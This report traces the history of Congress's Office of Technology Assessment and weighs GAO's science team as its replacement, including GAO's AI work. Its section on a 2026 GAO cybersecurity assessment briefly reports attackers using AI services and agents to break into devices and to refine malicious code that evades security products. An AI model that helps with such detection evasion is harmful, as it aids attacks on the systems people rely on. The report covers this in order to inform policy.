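# GAO technology assessment and the legacy of the Office of Technology Assessment

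## What technology assessment is and how the OTA did it until 1995

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a United States congressional agency that studied the likely effects of new technologies on society. Congress created it in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since taken up similar work, and some members of Congress have tried to bring OTA back, most recently with artificial intelligence in mind. The choice between relying on GAO and reviving OTA depends a good deal on what OTA did and why it closed.

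A technology assessment is a study of the likely good and bad effects of a technology, written to inform policy choices. There is no single agreed definition, but the closest to an official one is in *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, the law in which the U.S. Congress set up OTA to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The act required OTA to identify impacts, trace cause and effect where it could, look for other methods or programmes that would reach the same goal, compare the effects of those alternatives, and point out where the evidence was too thin to support an estimate.

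A technology assessment goes further than a forecast because it compares alternatives. A forecaster estimates what a technology will be able to do and by when. An assessor needs a similar estimate but must also work out what would follow from each course Congress might take. Auditors mostly look at programmes already under way. The Office of Technology Assessment named this as GAO's main concern at the time in *The OTA Legacy*, the archive it published on closing.

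Assessment also differs from expert recommendation. The National Academies, the private scientific bodies that Congress often consults, generally bring experts to a consensus about what Congress should do. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2006 that many members do not want this: they want the options, with the pros and cons of each, so that they can make up their own minds. Peha's argument appears in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history of the agency updated in 2020. (The Congressional Research Service, or CRS, is the part of the Library of Congress that answers research requests from members and their staff.)

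*The Genie in the Bottle*, an article published in *Resources* around the time of the Act, argued that assessment could promote technology as well as restrain it, because companies may neglect a desirable technology when no single producer can keep the profits for long.

Congress wanted its own source of advice because it got most of its expertise from the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. In the 1972 debate, Representative Charles Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Some members doubted from the start that a new agency was needed and proposed giving the job to CRS or GAO.

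### From request to release

A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed OTA. OTA's director was a thirteenth, nonvoting member. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for a six-year term and could issue subpoenas, and executive agencies had to give OTA information when it asked.

Only the chair of a congressional committee, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start an assessment. A chair could act on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*, most requests came from the chair and the senior minority member together. Warner's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited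 a Senate aide's remark that OTA was continually "lobbying" legislators to ask for studies.

OTA staff first checked that the agency had the resources for a study and that interest in it was broad and bipartisan. The director then proposed it to the board. For example, Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, and Representative John Dingell, a Democrat, wrote to OTA in support of a study on how to find out which medical treatments work. The board approved it in August 1992 and work began on 1 October, according to the method appendix of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Identifying Health Technologies That Work*. Warner found that board meetings averaged less than an hour and that members usually approved proposals by acclamation, because their aides had already done the bargaining.

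OTA then set up a small project team and an advisory panel, typically 12 to 20 people from science, engineering, industry, labour and consumer groups. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA looked for panel members who disagreed and did not ask them to reach a consensus. The agency alone was responsible for the contents. Outside contractors did much of the analysis and many of the case studies.

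As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers might then comment on a draft, and the project team decided which criticisms to accept. The director sent the final version to the board with a memo setting out the main criticisms and OTA's responses. The board's review usually took about two weeks. In OTA's 1976 study of medical technology, the panel went through a nearly complete draft page by page on 31 March, and the board approved release on 13 April. OTA sent the report to the requesting committee and a summary to every member of Congress, then released the report to the public.

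By convention, a full OTA report analysed a problem and set out policy options, or possible courses of action with their advantages and drawbacks, without recommending any of them. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review by five staff members, examined 18 reports, two from each of the agency's nine programmes, and found explicit or implied recommendations in seven. It also found that the Act had never prohibited recommendations, although many OTA staff believed it had.

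The options were the weak part of the work. About eight of the 18 reports had little or no analysis of the options they listed, such as estimates of cost or effectiveness. Programme managers had picked the reports, so the sample is unlikely to make OTA's work look worse than it was. When the reviewers asked how project directors had developed their options, the most common answers were staff brainstorming and the director "sitting and thinking". Even so, almost all the outside experts and congressional staff the reviewers consulted agreed that OTA was the best organisation for technology policy analysis, or close to it.

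OTA was a small agency. From fiscal 1985 Congress capped its staff employees at 143, and temporary appointments brought the total to about 200. Its appropriation rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. The Congressional Research Service counted about 750 OTA publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Full assessments cost an average of $500,000 in the mid-1980s. They often took 18 months or more, and the 1993 reviewers put the average at 24 months.

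### The complaints

Both friends and critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) complained that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chair of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often came well after Congress had made its decisions. OTA's defenders reply that the agency also gave briefings, testimony and short memoranda while a study was in progress, and that committees sometimes asked too late. OTA's reviewers added that some late reports had influenced laws passed about five years later. They also found two good reports in their sample that experienced directors had produced quickly. This is a reasonable defense for slow-moving subjects, but it helps much less with fast-moving ones. Congressional staff told the reviewers they were frustrated that OTA could not do a more modest assessment, with options, when a bill was pressing.

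Senator Jim Sasser, whose subcommittee controlled OTA's money, said in 1979 that he heard from time to time that the agency "very often" duplicated studies by GAO, CRS and the Congressional Budget Office. A House subcommittee had concluded in 1978 that no other legislative body could duplicate OTA's job. The four agencies met regularly and circulated status reports every two weeks to avoid overlap. They covered some of the same subjects, but the other three did not offer studies lasting a year or two, with a balanced panel and a bipartisan board behind them.

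Critics also said that OTA served a narrow group, since it answered chiefly to its board. Representative Marjorie Holt resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. In OTA's defence, minority members had half the votes and could get requests through a committee chair, and any member could ask for a briefing or a background paper. Still, most members had neither a chair's backing nor a friend on the board, and without one or the other they could not start a full assessment.

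The most damaging charge against OTA was bias. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, argued that no assessment can be fully objective, because people make value judgements in deciding what to study and how to frame it. OTA's own reviewers agreed. They found lapses of objectivity, some of them minor, in seven of the 18 reports they examined, and one report so one-sided that it could be accused of outright advocacy. They heard no complaint that OTA consistently favored either party. But an outside participant in their workshop complained that OTA typically offered options for more federal intervention over market solutions, and only a few of the 18 reports included any option for less intervention.

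### The missile defence paper

The hardest case for judging whether OTA was biased began with a speech by President Reagan in March 1983. The speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a research programme on defences against Soviet nuclear missiles. OTA commissioned Ashton Carter, a former OTA employee then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine whether weapons in space could shoot the missiles down soon after launch.

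*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) reviewed the candidate lasers and particle beams and the ways the Soviet Union could defeat them, including decoys, attacks on the defensive satellites, and rockets that burned out faster. The American MX missile burned for three minutes, during which a laser might hit it, but Defense Department studies suggested that a similar missile could burn out in under one minute if it gave up a quarter of its payload. Carter judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote" that neither public expectation nor national policy should rest on it. The paper gave arguments for and against less ambitious defences but reached no verdict.

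OTA released the paper in April 1984. On 4 June the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Taft, asked OTA's director, John Gibbons, to withdraw it. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent, and William Perry, a former Under Secretary of Defense. All three advised against withdrawal, and OTA kept the paper in print.

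In an attack for the Heritage Foundation that November, Warner accused OTA staff of putting the political goal of discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis, and of releasing classified information. Carter had links to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed missile defence. The paper was a background paper, a shorter format that did not need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without asking the board. Journalists and politicians then cited it as OTA's official finding. Three groups of experts, one from the programme's own office, had listed technical errors. Warner dismissed Gibbons's three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence.

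These charges are of unequal strength. Warner gave evidence of prior opposition for only one of the reviewers, Townes. A better objection was available, because Carter thanked Kent by name in the acknowledgements, so one of the three "independent" reviewers had already helped with the work. On secrecy, Carter held that the important physics was well known and that an unclassified account could be fully adequate. A Pentagon inquiry found that an Army office had advised Carter and OTA on the draft and that no one at the Pentagon was deliberately at fault. The paper's preface explains that a background paper is not a full assessment, but Gibbons read long passages of the paper to a Senate committee, so it is hard to blame confusion about its standing on readers alone. The paper also includes a sentence about what national policy should rest on, which is close to a recommendation.

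The substance of OTA's position held up better. Its later, longer study concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in earnest, as the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported in April 1988. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected that report. Yet he was also reviewing a Pentagon panel's advice to replace the planned first deployment of space weapons with less ambitious ground-based rockets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). So the episode is fairly good evidence that OTA's procedure was careless on a subject where carelessness could hurt it most, but weak evidence that its conclusions were political. Warner thought the agency's quality control was as careful as GAO's, and he wanted reform and tighter supervision by the board. Senator Jesse Helms was much harsher in 1988, calling OTA's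 work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted".

### The closure

Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995 and set out to cut Congress's own budget. The House bill for fiscal 1996 included no money for OTA. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill, argued that CRS and GAO already had scientific staff who "can do the same thing as OTA", and that the National Academies, universities or private contractors could do the rest. He conceded that OTA had "good, solid professionals" and did not attack its work.

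Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat from Hawaii, answered in the Senate debate that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that CRS was busy with members' requests. He also expected each of these agencies to face budget cuts or extra duties, leaving little room for OTA's specialised work. The Senate Appropriations Committee wanted OTA closed but objected to moving its functions into CRS. It argued that the two agencies differed in purpose, methods and governance, and that a merger would harm CRS. These differences, if real, weaken Packard's argument because they suggest that CRS was not already doing OTA's job.

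That merger was the compromise that nearly saved the office. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed cutting OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million, eliminating about 50 of its 190 jobs and moving the rest into the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The House backed Houghton's version by 228 to 201, but then rejected it by 213 to 214 on the vote to write it into the bill. Democrats protested that the leadership had ignored two of their members who were trying to vote, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), published by FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. Leaders agreed to set the result aside, and on 22 June the House adopted the plan by 220 to 204, according to the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). The CRS history describes the plan as not passed, which is true only in the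 sense that the final law did not include it.

In the Senate, Ernest Hollings proposed a similar amount of funding to keep OTA open, but the proposal failed on 20 July by 54 to 45. Negotiators from the two chambers then had to settle the difference. *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from the newsletter of COSSA, a social science association, reports that they had agreed to close the agency by the end of the month. OTA shut on 29 September 1995, with $3.6 million to wind up its affairs.

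Republican leaders explained the closure as part of budget cuts that began with Congress itself. Hamilton (1995), in *Congressional Reform*, put the reduction in the House's own funding at 8 per cent and listed GAO and the Government Printing Office among the other agencies due to shrink. Those agencies survived at a smaller size, as OTA would have under Houghton's plan. The original House bill was also $26 million below its spending limit, more than OTA's whole budget. The need to save money explains why OTA was vulnerable, but not why the leadership refused to keep a smaller version.

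Vary Coates, in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* (1995), thought that other factors "were clearly also at play". Partisan distrust is the obvious candidate, since the Speaker opposed Houghton's plan and Senate Republicans as a group were on record for abolition. In 1984 Orrin Hatch had asked the Senate Ethics Committee to look into the Carter paper on missile defence, and Ted Stevens had warned that such partisan subjects could destroy the office. Yet both Republicans put their names to the Hollings amendment to save it, so old grievances over missile defence do not neatly explain the distrust. It was strongest among the party's leaders, while some of the Republicans who knew OTA best defended the office.

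A third, more recent explanation comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), in which Erica Goldman argues that OTA had earned the trust of both parties by the late 1980s and closed for lack of demand: "Too few members ever used it." The rule on requests makes this plausible, because OTA's customers were committee chairs, and the Democratic chairs it had served lost their posts in January 1995. The vote of 220 House members to keep the office in some form is weaker evidence against this explanation than it looks, since voting for an agency is much easier than using it. Low demand probably explains why closing OTA did the leadership so little political damage.

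It cannot explain the outcome alone, because a handful of negotiators made the decision. Judging by their earlier votes, all but one of the likely Republican negotiators seemed to oppose keeping OTA, according to AIP's FYI's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). The leadership's hostility therefore decided the matter. The budget gave leaders the occasion to act, and they met little resistance because demand was thin.

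Congress ended OTA's funding but never repealed the 1972 Act that created it. The 2011 edition of the U.S. Code still listed the office, its board and its duties under *Office of Technology Assessment*, and the Congressional Research Service confirmed in 2020 that the authority remained in force. Congress could therefore reopen OTA in its old form without a new law to create the office, but it would need to appropriate money and fill the board and the advisory council.

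## How GAO took over technology assessment and what it gives Congress on AI

Congress did not choose a successor when it closed OTA. Some years later it began asking GAO for individual studies through report language, the instructions in the committee reports that accompany spending bills. These instructions guide an agency but are not law.

### From a pilot to a permanent team

In 2001 House and Senate negotiators on the fiscal 2002 spending bill directed GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot technology assessment and report to the Senate by 15 June 2002, but did not name a topic. Three senators asked for a study of border control technologies, and GAO chose biometrics, the identification of people by physical features such as fingerprints. GAO followed its usual audit procedures and added two meetings that the National Academies helped convene. Thirty-five outside experts advised on the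 technology and how it would affect privacy and civil liberties. GAO published the report in November 2002, five months after the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress liked the idea of GAO doing technology assessment but was slow to commit to it. In 2004 a senator and a House member introduced similar bills to write that role into law. The Senate version would have let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, start assessments or take requests from either chamber or any committee, and it provided for peer review, a five-member advisory panel and $2 million a year. Neither bill got out of committee. The House also rejected an amendment that would have given GAO $30 million for a technology assessment centre. The Senate Appropriations Committee wanted to limit future assessments to nationally significant issues that had the support of leaders in both chambers.

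GAO continued to publish few technology assessments. The list it gave the appropriations subcommittees (GAO, 2019) shows none between January 2006 and July 2010, although Congress had let GAO spend up to $2.5 million on such studies in fiscal 2008. Committee reports for fiscal 2011 to 2014 included no direction to GAO on technology assessment. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 assessments published from 2002 to April 2020, fewer than one a year.

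In 2018, House and Senate negotiators encouraged GAO to create "a new more prominent office" for science and technology and gave it 180 days to produce a plan. GAO set up the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) on 29 January 2019, mostly by combining existing groups. It planned for the team to grow from 49 staff to as many as 140.

The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2020 that none of this gave GAO a statutory mandate for technology assessment. But GAO had told the subcommittees a year earlier that Congress had authorised the programme permanently around the time of the fiscal 2008 appropriations act. The Research Service's reading looks better, because when GAO later described that act, it mentioned only the $2.5 million, and the call for a permanent function came from a Senate committee report.

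The position does not appear to have changed since. GAO published *Science and Technology* (2025), an account of its scientific work for Congress, again in response to instructions in House and Senate committee reports. GAO can still do the work lawfully because it may take requests from Congress or act on the Comptroller General's authority. But Congress could end the function without repealing any law, by withdrawing its support in the next spending bill. OTA, by contrast, still has a law in force but no funding.

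### How GAO makes an assessment

GAO teams follow the agency's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021). An assessment can begin when a committee or member requests it, a law requires it, or the Comptroller General decides to start one. GAO often starts assessments itself to serve several committees at once. For instance, it says its 2023 assessment of fusion energy addressed the interests of four committees and eight other members. GAO has no equivalent of OTA's board, so it acts more quickly, but members have less of a stake in the choice of subjects.

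Senior managers first assess the job's risk and decide whether to accept it. The team then talks to any requesters, reads the existing research, and checks with other bodies, such as the Congressional Research Service, that may have covered the subject. It draws up a table that lists each research question with the information needed, where to get it, the method and the likely limitations. Managers must approve this design before the main research begins.

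GAO looks for outside experts in government, industry, universities and nonprofit groups, often with help from the National Academies, and commonly brings them together for a meeting. By September 2022 it had drawn on 280 experts for 19 assessments, about 15 for each, according to GAO (2022). These experts stay in touch with the team and may also review its draft. Their review helps catch technical errors, but it means some outside reviewers are judging a study they helped shape.

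The draft then goes through the checks that GAO applies to its audits. An independent analyst verifies the source of every piece of information. Lawyers and specialists in research methods review the text, and federal agencies and outside experts comment on it. Staff must also certify every two weeks that they remain independent with respect to their work.

The treatment of policy options is newer. The team first defines a policy objective, worded to avoid favouring one course of action. For an assessment of AI in patient care, the objective was to maximise the benefits of AI tools and mitigate the challenges. The team then looks for actions that legislatures, agencies, standards bodies or companies could take, and may compare them on cost, legal implications, ease of implementation and the risk of unintended consequences. It presents the opportunities and drawbacks of each option but does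 not rank the options overall.

Offering policy options is close to what OTA was supposed to do, but GAO started late. GAO reported that by February 2021 only four of its assessments had included them. The earliest was from November 2019, when GAO had been publishing assessments for 17 years. GAO has since redesigned the options to be more specific and to name the policymakers who could carry them out, after advice from the Polaris Council, a group of outside experts it formed in 2020.

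Under the handbook, each team sets its own dates in a project plan. The March 2025 figures allow a rough estimate of how long an assessment usually takes. GAO issued six assessments in 2024 and had either seven or nine under way the following February (it gives both numbers). At a steady pace, that implies about 14 to 18 months each, though the estimate would be too high if GAO was starting assessments faster than it finished them. GAO is probably faster than OTA, which averaged 24 months, but a full assessment still takes a long time.

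### What an audit does differently

An auditor examines how an agency runs a programme and tells the agency what to fix. The policy options in a technology assessment are not addressed to anyone in particular, and GAO does not endorse any of them.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit-type report published in October 2026, shows the difference. A Senate committee had asked GAO, in a committee report, to review how the Defense Department was carrying out its policy on responsible AI, meaning its approach to keeping its AI systems safe, trustworthy and lawful. GAO found that the office in charge had problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the office define the roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule of the forum where officials discuss these issues, and that it address its workforce needs. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out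 GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

Audit recommendations are easy to follow up. Between 2019 and March 2025, STAA issued 67 audit reports with 210 recommendations. Agencies agreed with 194 of them and had implemented 94, according to GAO. Technology assessments are harder to track because nobody has to respond to the policy options in them. Congress may find an option useful or ignore it without leaving a record that GAO could count.

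### Staff and output

STAA grew from 49 people in 2019 to 98 in 2020 and 166 by the end of fiscal 2024. GAO expected 175 by the end of fiscal 2025 if Congress provided the money. The staff held more than 100 advanced degrees in scientific and technical fields, including 42 doctorates.

Not all of these people work on technology assessments. From 2019 to March 2025, the team published 32 assessments and more than twice as many audits. In 2024 it also contributed expertise to 212 GAO reports, and its 15-person Innovation Lab builds data tools for auditors. Headcount is therefore a poor measure of how much assessment Congress is getting. The number of assessments is a better measure, and it has risen sharply from the 12 that STAA had issued by mid-2022.

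The team also offers help that Congress can use sooner. By March 2025 it had published 53 Science & Tech Spotlights, two-page explainers that usually take about three months to prepare and end with questions for policymakers. In 2024 it gave more than 90 technical consultations, some within 24 hours, to over a dozen committees and more than 20 members or their staff. In a consultation, the team might comment on a draft bill, brief staff or suggest questions for a hearing. GAO's chief scientist also holds weekly office hours in a House office building.

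These services partly address the old complaint that OTA could not help when a bill was pressing. They also reach members who are not chairs or ranking minority members of committees or subcommittees. In 2024 GAO began sending senior officials as "ambassadors" to these members, and the officials contacted more than 150 of them that year. Far fewer members received a consultation.

### GAO's work on AI

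GAO published its first technology assessment of AI in March 2018, before STAA existed, and based it on a forum of experts. STAA published its first AI assessment in 2019 and had produced seven more by March 2025. Three of the eight covered AI in medicine, specifically drug development, patient care and diagnosis, and GAO issued them jointly with the National Academy of Medicine. In another, GAO found that machine learning could improve forecasts of storms, floods and wildfires but that some rural areas lacked enough data, and it offered five policy options.

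In 2024 the team published two assessments of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. GAO has also changed its procedures so that it can issue shorter assessments faster, and it lists the development of generative AI among the topics it has handled this way. This is sensible because AI can change a great deal in 18 months. Most of the earlier AI assessments cover a single field, which suits the committees that oversee medicine or weather forecasting but is less helpful to a member who wants to know what more capable general-purpose systems would do across many fields.

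GAO had published five Spotlights on AI by March 2025. One on deepfakes, from March 2024, explained how software detects fake audio and video and how digital watermarks can help authenticate genuine recordings. It warned that detection tools worked poorly in real conditions and that identifying a fake might not stop it from spreading. Another, from September 2024, covered generative AI in health care and noted that most of the tools were still largely untested in real-life settings. A Spotlight is two pages long, which is enough to give a staff member a working grasp of a technology but too short to compare policies in any depth.

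The consultations are probably closer to the writing of laws. GAO counted more than 67 on AI in 2023 and 2024. Its experts once advised committee staff for six months on several important AI bills before the committee met to amend them. In July 2024 they returned comments on a committee chair's draft AI bill in less than a day. Outsiders can see little of this work, so it is hard to tell whether the advice was good or whether the committees took it.

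The AI Accountability Framework of 2021 gives agencies and auditors practices for managing AI systems under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. An agency can use it to check, for example, whether it is monitoring a system properly. The framework helps the government use AI responsibly, but it is not a study of AI's effects on society.

In May 2026 GAO published another framework, for comparing the United States with other countries in AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on a literature search and on interviews, a survey and meetings with experts. An analyst using the framework first chooses an outcome that matters, such as influence over global technical standards, then picks indicators, analyses the data and develops policy options. GAO suggests that the resulting rankings could inform policies to help American companies export AI.

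Much of GAO's other recent work on AI is auditing. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), GAO reported that federal agencies had more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024 and urged them to collect and apply lessons from their purchases. An STAA director was one of the report's two contacts. In a separate 2026 audit of AI and privacy, GAO made two recommendations to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that issues government-wide guidance on AI.

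### A recent assessment: AI and cybersecurity

On 20 November 2026 GAO released a technology assessment of AI in cyberattacks and cyber defence. The team asked how AI has improved attackers' abilities, how defenders use it, what difficulties they face, and what policies might help. It reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in agencies, universities and industry, and held an expert meeting over several days.

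GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concluded that AI has made attacks faster, more precise and easier to carry out on a large scale. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign, reportedly breaking into devices with stolen credentials. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check. In a case from June, attackers set several AI agents to work testing malicious code against security products, so that they could refine ways to avoid detection. (An AI agent is a system that can carry out a complex task with little human input.)

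Defenders also use generative AI to find flaws in source code and sift large amounts of network data. But the experts pointed to the cost of the tools, a shortage of skilled staff, fragmented regulation and too little data sharing. There are also no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence, which makes it hard for Congress to set rules for its use.

The team grouped 16 policy options under four goals. Four options would fill gaps in cybersecurity guidance and practice, three would expand research, seven would govern AI tools over their lifetime, and two would strengthen the workforce. Some are quite restrictive, such as requiring a human to authorise any consequential action that an AI system initiates, or limiting autonomous AI in important functions until someone has certified it. Others, such as applying basic security practices better, would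 meet little opposition in principle. Members would learn more from the options that require giving something up. The human authorisation rule, for example, could slow down a defence that depends on speed.

The June attack took place only five months before publication, so the evidence was fairly recent, which is good for a full assessment with an expert meeting and outside review. But GAO was describing a threat that already existed, which is useful to legislators but is not early warning.

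### Looking further ahead

Horizon scanning is meant to give early warning of developments that may matter later, before anyone has asked about them. GAO's chief scientist and a group of STAA analysts meet regularly to follow new developments in science. In November 2024 GAO began a periodic series called *On the Horizon*, which looks about ten years ahead. The first report covered gene editing, biodegradable plastics and semiconductor crystals manufactured in space. It did not feature AI, though GAO said a future report could examine AI's long-term prospects.

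The Center for Strategic Foresight, which is separate from STAA, looks for emerging issues of any kind that policymakers may face, and its work informs GAO's strategic planning. STAA studies particular technologies and writes about them for Congress. The center drew attention to AI, deepfakes and quantum computing as early as 2018. Working out the consequences of such technologies is much harder than identifying them, and Congress depends on STAA's assessments for that.

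GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes goals on AI and other emerging technologies. Will (2026) reported in October, in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*, that GAO intends to hire AI experts and monitor the government's own use of AI. The new experts could strengthen GAO's technology assessments, but monitoring agencies is audit work and will compete for their time.

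## Whether GAO's team is an adequate substitute for the OTA

The case for GAO as a substitute is that its science team publishes technology assessments with policy options, employs scientists and engineers, and belongs to an agency that Congress already trusts for audits. A second office would cost money and duplicate much of this work. Ron Packard made a version of this argument in 1995, seven years before GAO published its first technology assessment, and it is much more plausible now. Even supporters of OTA accept part of it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science* says that the creation of STAA was the closest Congress had come to reviving OTA in 24 years, but that Congress still needed more expertise.

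GAO's team is an adequate substitute for OTA only if its reports are about as good as OTA's, people with the right expertise write them, and GAO's auditing habits don't interfere with the work. The team also has to manage without a board of members of Congress like OTA's, and its work has to be reasonably safe from budget cuts.

### The 2019 review

In 2018 Congress told CRS to commission an outside review of the scientific advice available to members. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studies how government works and is separate from the scientific National Academies, produced the review, *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019). A five-member panel oversaw the work, and its staff interviewed 127 people, including members of Congress, congressional aides and former OTA employees. The panel sorted the support Congress needs into six kinds and found gaps in four.

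| Kind of support | What it involves | Position in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | Facts and short overviews, within three weeks | CRS generally met the need |
| Networking | Access to outside experts | Modest gap |
| Consultation | Continuing personal advice, with recommendations on request | Modest gap |
| Short- to medium-term reports | 3 to 20 pages with policy options, within a year | Modest gap |
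| Technology assessments | 50 to 200 pages, in one to two years | GAO generally met the need |
| Horizon scanning | 20 to 60 pages on emerging trends, in 6 to 18 months | Gap |

The panel then scored three ways of filling the gaps. It rated strengthening GAO and CRS as easy and durable but only moderately desirable, partly because some interviewees doubted that audits and assessments could thrive in one agency. A new agency scored high on desirability but low on durability, because the panel thought it would be as politically vulnerable as OTA had been, since Congress could pass laws without it.

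The panel recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. That office would do horizon scanning and help committees recruit their own science advisers. Its head would also lead a council to keep GAO and CRS from duplicating each other's work.

Thomas (2019) reported in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* that the review complicated a growing campaign to revive OTA. But the review is weak evidence against revival. The "new agency" in the panel's comparison was not much like OTA, since it would have written medium-length reports and done horizon scanning while GAO kept the full assessments. The panel also assumed that a new agency would perform well, because there was nothing yet to observe.

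According to the Congressional Research Service, the panel did not evaluate a revived OTA because Congress had been building up technology assessment at GAO since 2002. This is a sensible reason to expect GAO to keep the job. However, Congress had asked whether it needed a separate body like the former OTA, and the panel never scored that option against GAO.

### Reports and policy options

Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, complained that GAO's assessments before STAA had lacked the policy options that made OTA's reports valuable. (Zach Graves worked for the Lincoln Network, a technology policy group, and Daniel Schuman for Demand Progress, an advocacy organisation. They wrote the paper for Harvard's Ash Center.)

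That complaint is now out of date. GAO offered five options in its assessment of natural hazards and 11 in a 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine, which aims to restore or replace damaged cells, tissues and organs. One of the 11 was to give smaller companies better access to federal regulatory experts. GAO also set out what policymakers should consider when evaluating each option.

The number of options is a poor guide to how well GAO analysed them. But options were the weak part of OTA's own reports, so GAO's current practice is probably no worse than OTA's typical practice, even if it falls short of OTA's best work.

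Some of the people the National Academy of Public Administration interviewed thought GAO's assessments were good, and others thought they lacked the depth of OTA's. The Academy's panel found no agreement on how to measure quality.

Independent evaluations are scarce. Outside experts who reviewed GAO's first assessment, on biometrics, concluded that GAO "did a very good job", but that was a single report from 2002. *Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress* (Blair, 2020) compared Congress's options, but Peter Blair is a former assistant director of OTA and so not a neutral judge. Nobody appears to have examined STAA's recent reports as closely as reviewers examined OTA's in 1993.

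### Staff

Senator Inouye's objection in 1995 that GAO lacked scientists no longer holds. GAO reports that 48 per cent of its technology assessment staff held doctorates in science and technology in 2019.

The criticism has persisted in a milder form. In November 2022 the writer Matthew Mittelsteadt argued that GAO lacked a "robust corps of dedicated experts" and that its research was "glacial". Tim Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, replied in The Hill that GAO had hired more than 140 interdisciplinary staff since 2019 and worked with 23 congressional committees. He also listed 21 COVID-19 publications, on subjects from vaccine safety to wastewater surveillance.

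Persons showed that GAO had experts, but not that they worked only on technology assessment. STAA's scientists also work on audits, and several people told the National Academy of Public Administration that assessments might get less attention as a result. GAO officials acknowledged the risk and said they would write guidance giving assessments priority. As a firmer safeguard, the panel wanted a core team within STAA that would do no audit work.

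Graves and Schuman estimate that a little less than half of STAA's resources went to technology assessment. If that was still true at the end of fiscal 2024, about 80 of the team's 166 people were assessing technology, compared with OTA's 143 permanent staff. GAO has the expertise, but Congress may well have fewer people assessing technology than it had before 1995.

OTA had brought in outsiders for particular projects. Some interviewees thought government personnel rules would prevent GAO from doing the same, but the panel found no structural barrier.

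### Audit culture

Auditors usually compare a programme with a standard, but people assessing a new technology often have no standard and must decide which effects matter before estimating them. The outside experts who praised GAO's biometrics report also warned that the agency's audit culture was "quite different" from the one that good technology assessment requires.

Graves and Schuman shared this worry. They thought GAO's factual style served it well in audits but might not suit subjects such as the ethics of gene editing or the effects of social media on democracy. They therefore proposed that GAO concentrate on federal programmes and spending, while a small new office would study emerging technologies and the regulation of private companies.

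Graves was still concerned a year later. In a letter in *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Graves praised STAA's "commendable progress" but listed GAO's "risk-averse culture and bureaucracy" among the team's main challenges. The Foundation for American Innovation (formerly the Lincoln Network) published the same letter. Because these doubts all come from one critic, they should not count as separate findings.

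Richard Sclove made a different objection in the same set of letters. Sclove agreed that GAO was exceptionally well suited to impartial technical analysis, but argued that analysing a technology's social and ethical side always involves relying on some values to choose and frame the questions, so GAO could damage its reputation for impartiality if it tried. Sclove wanted another body to do this work, with historians, philosophers and social scientists on its staff and ordinary citizens taking part.

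In response to the point about culture, GAO officials told the National Academy of Public Administration that the agency began in 1921 by checking payment vouchers, then took up programme evaluation in the early 1970s and hired scientists, actuaries and policy analysts to do it. GAO also builds models to project the government's long-term finances.

This is good evidence that GAO can learn new kinds of work. It is weaker evidence that GAO can handle questions about values, because programme evaluators still have a programme's stated goals to judge it against. However, GAO's biometrics study did cover privacy and civil liberties, so GAO has some experience with such questions.

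The objection also applies to OTA. Graves and Schuman cite Sclove's finding that OTA rarely considered how a technology might affect the conditions that democracy depends on. Congress would probably still lack this kind of analysis if it reopened OTA with the same methods.

### The missing board

OTA's board gave 12 members of Congress a personal stake in the office. Graves and Schuman note that OTA's strongest Republican supporters were board members, and they doubt that many members would feel the same ownership of a team inside GAO.

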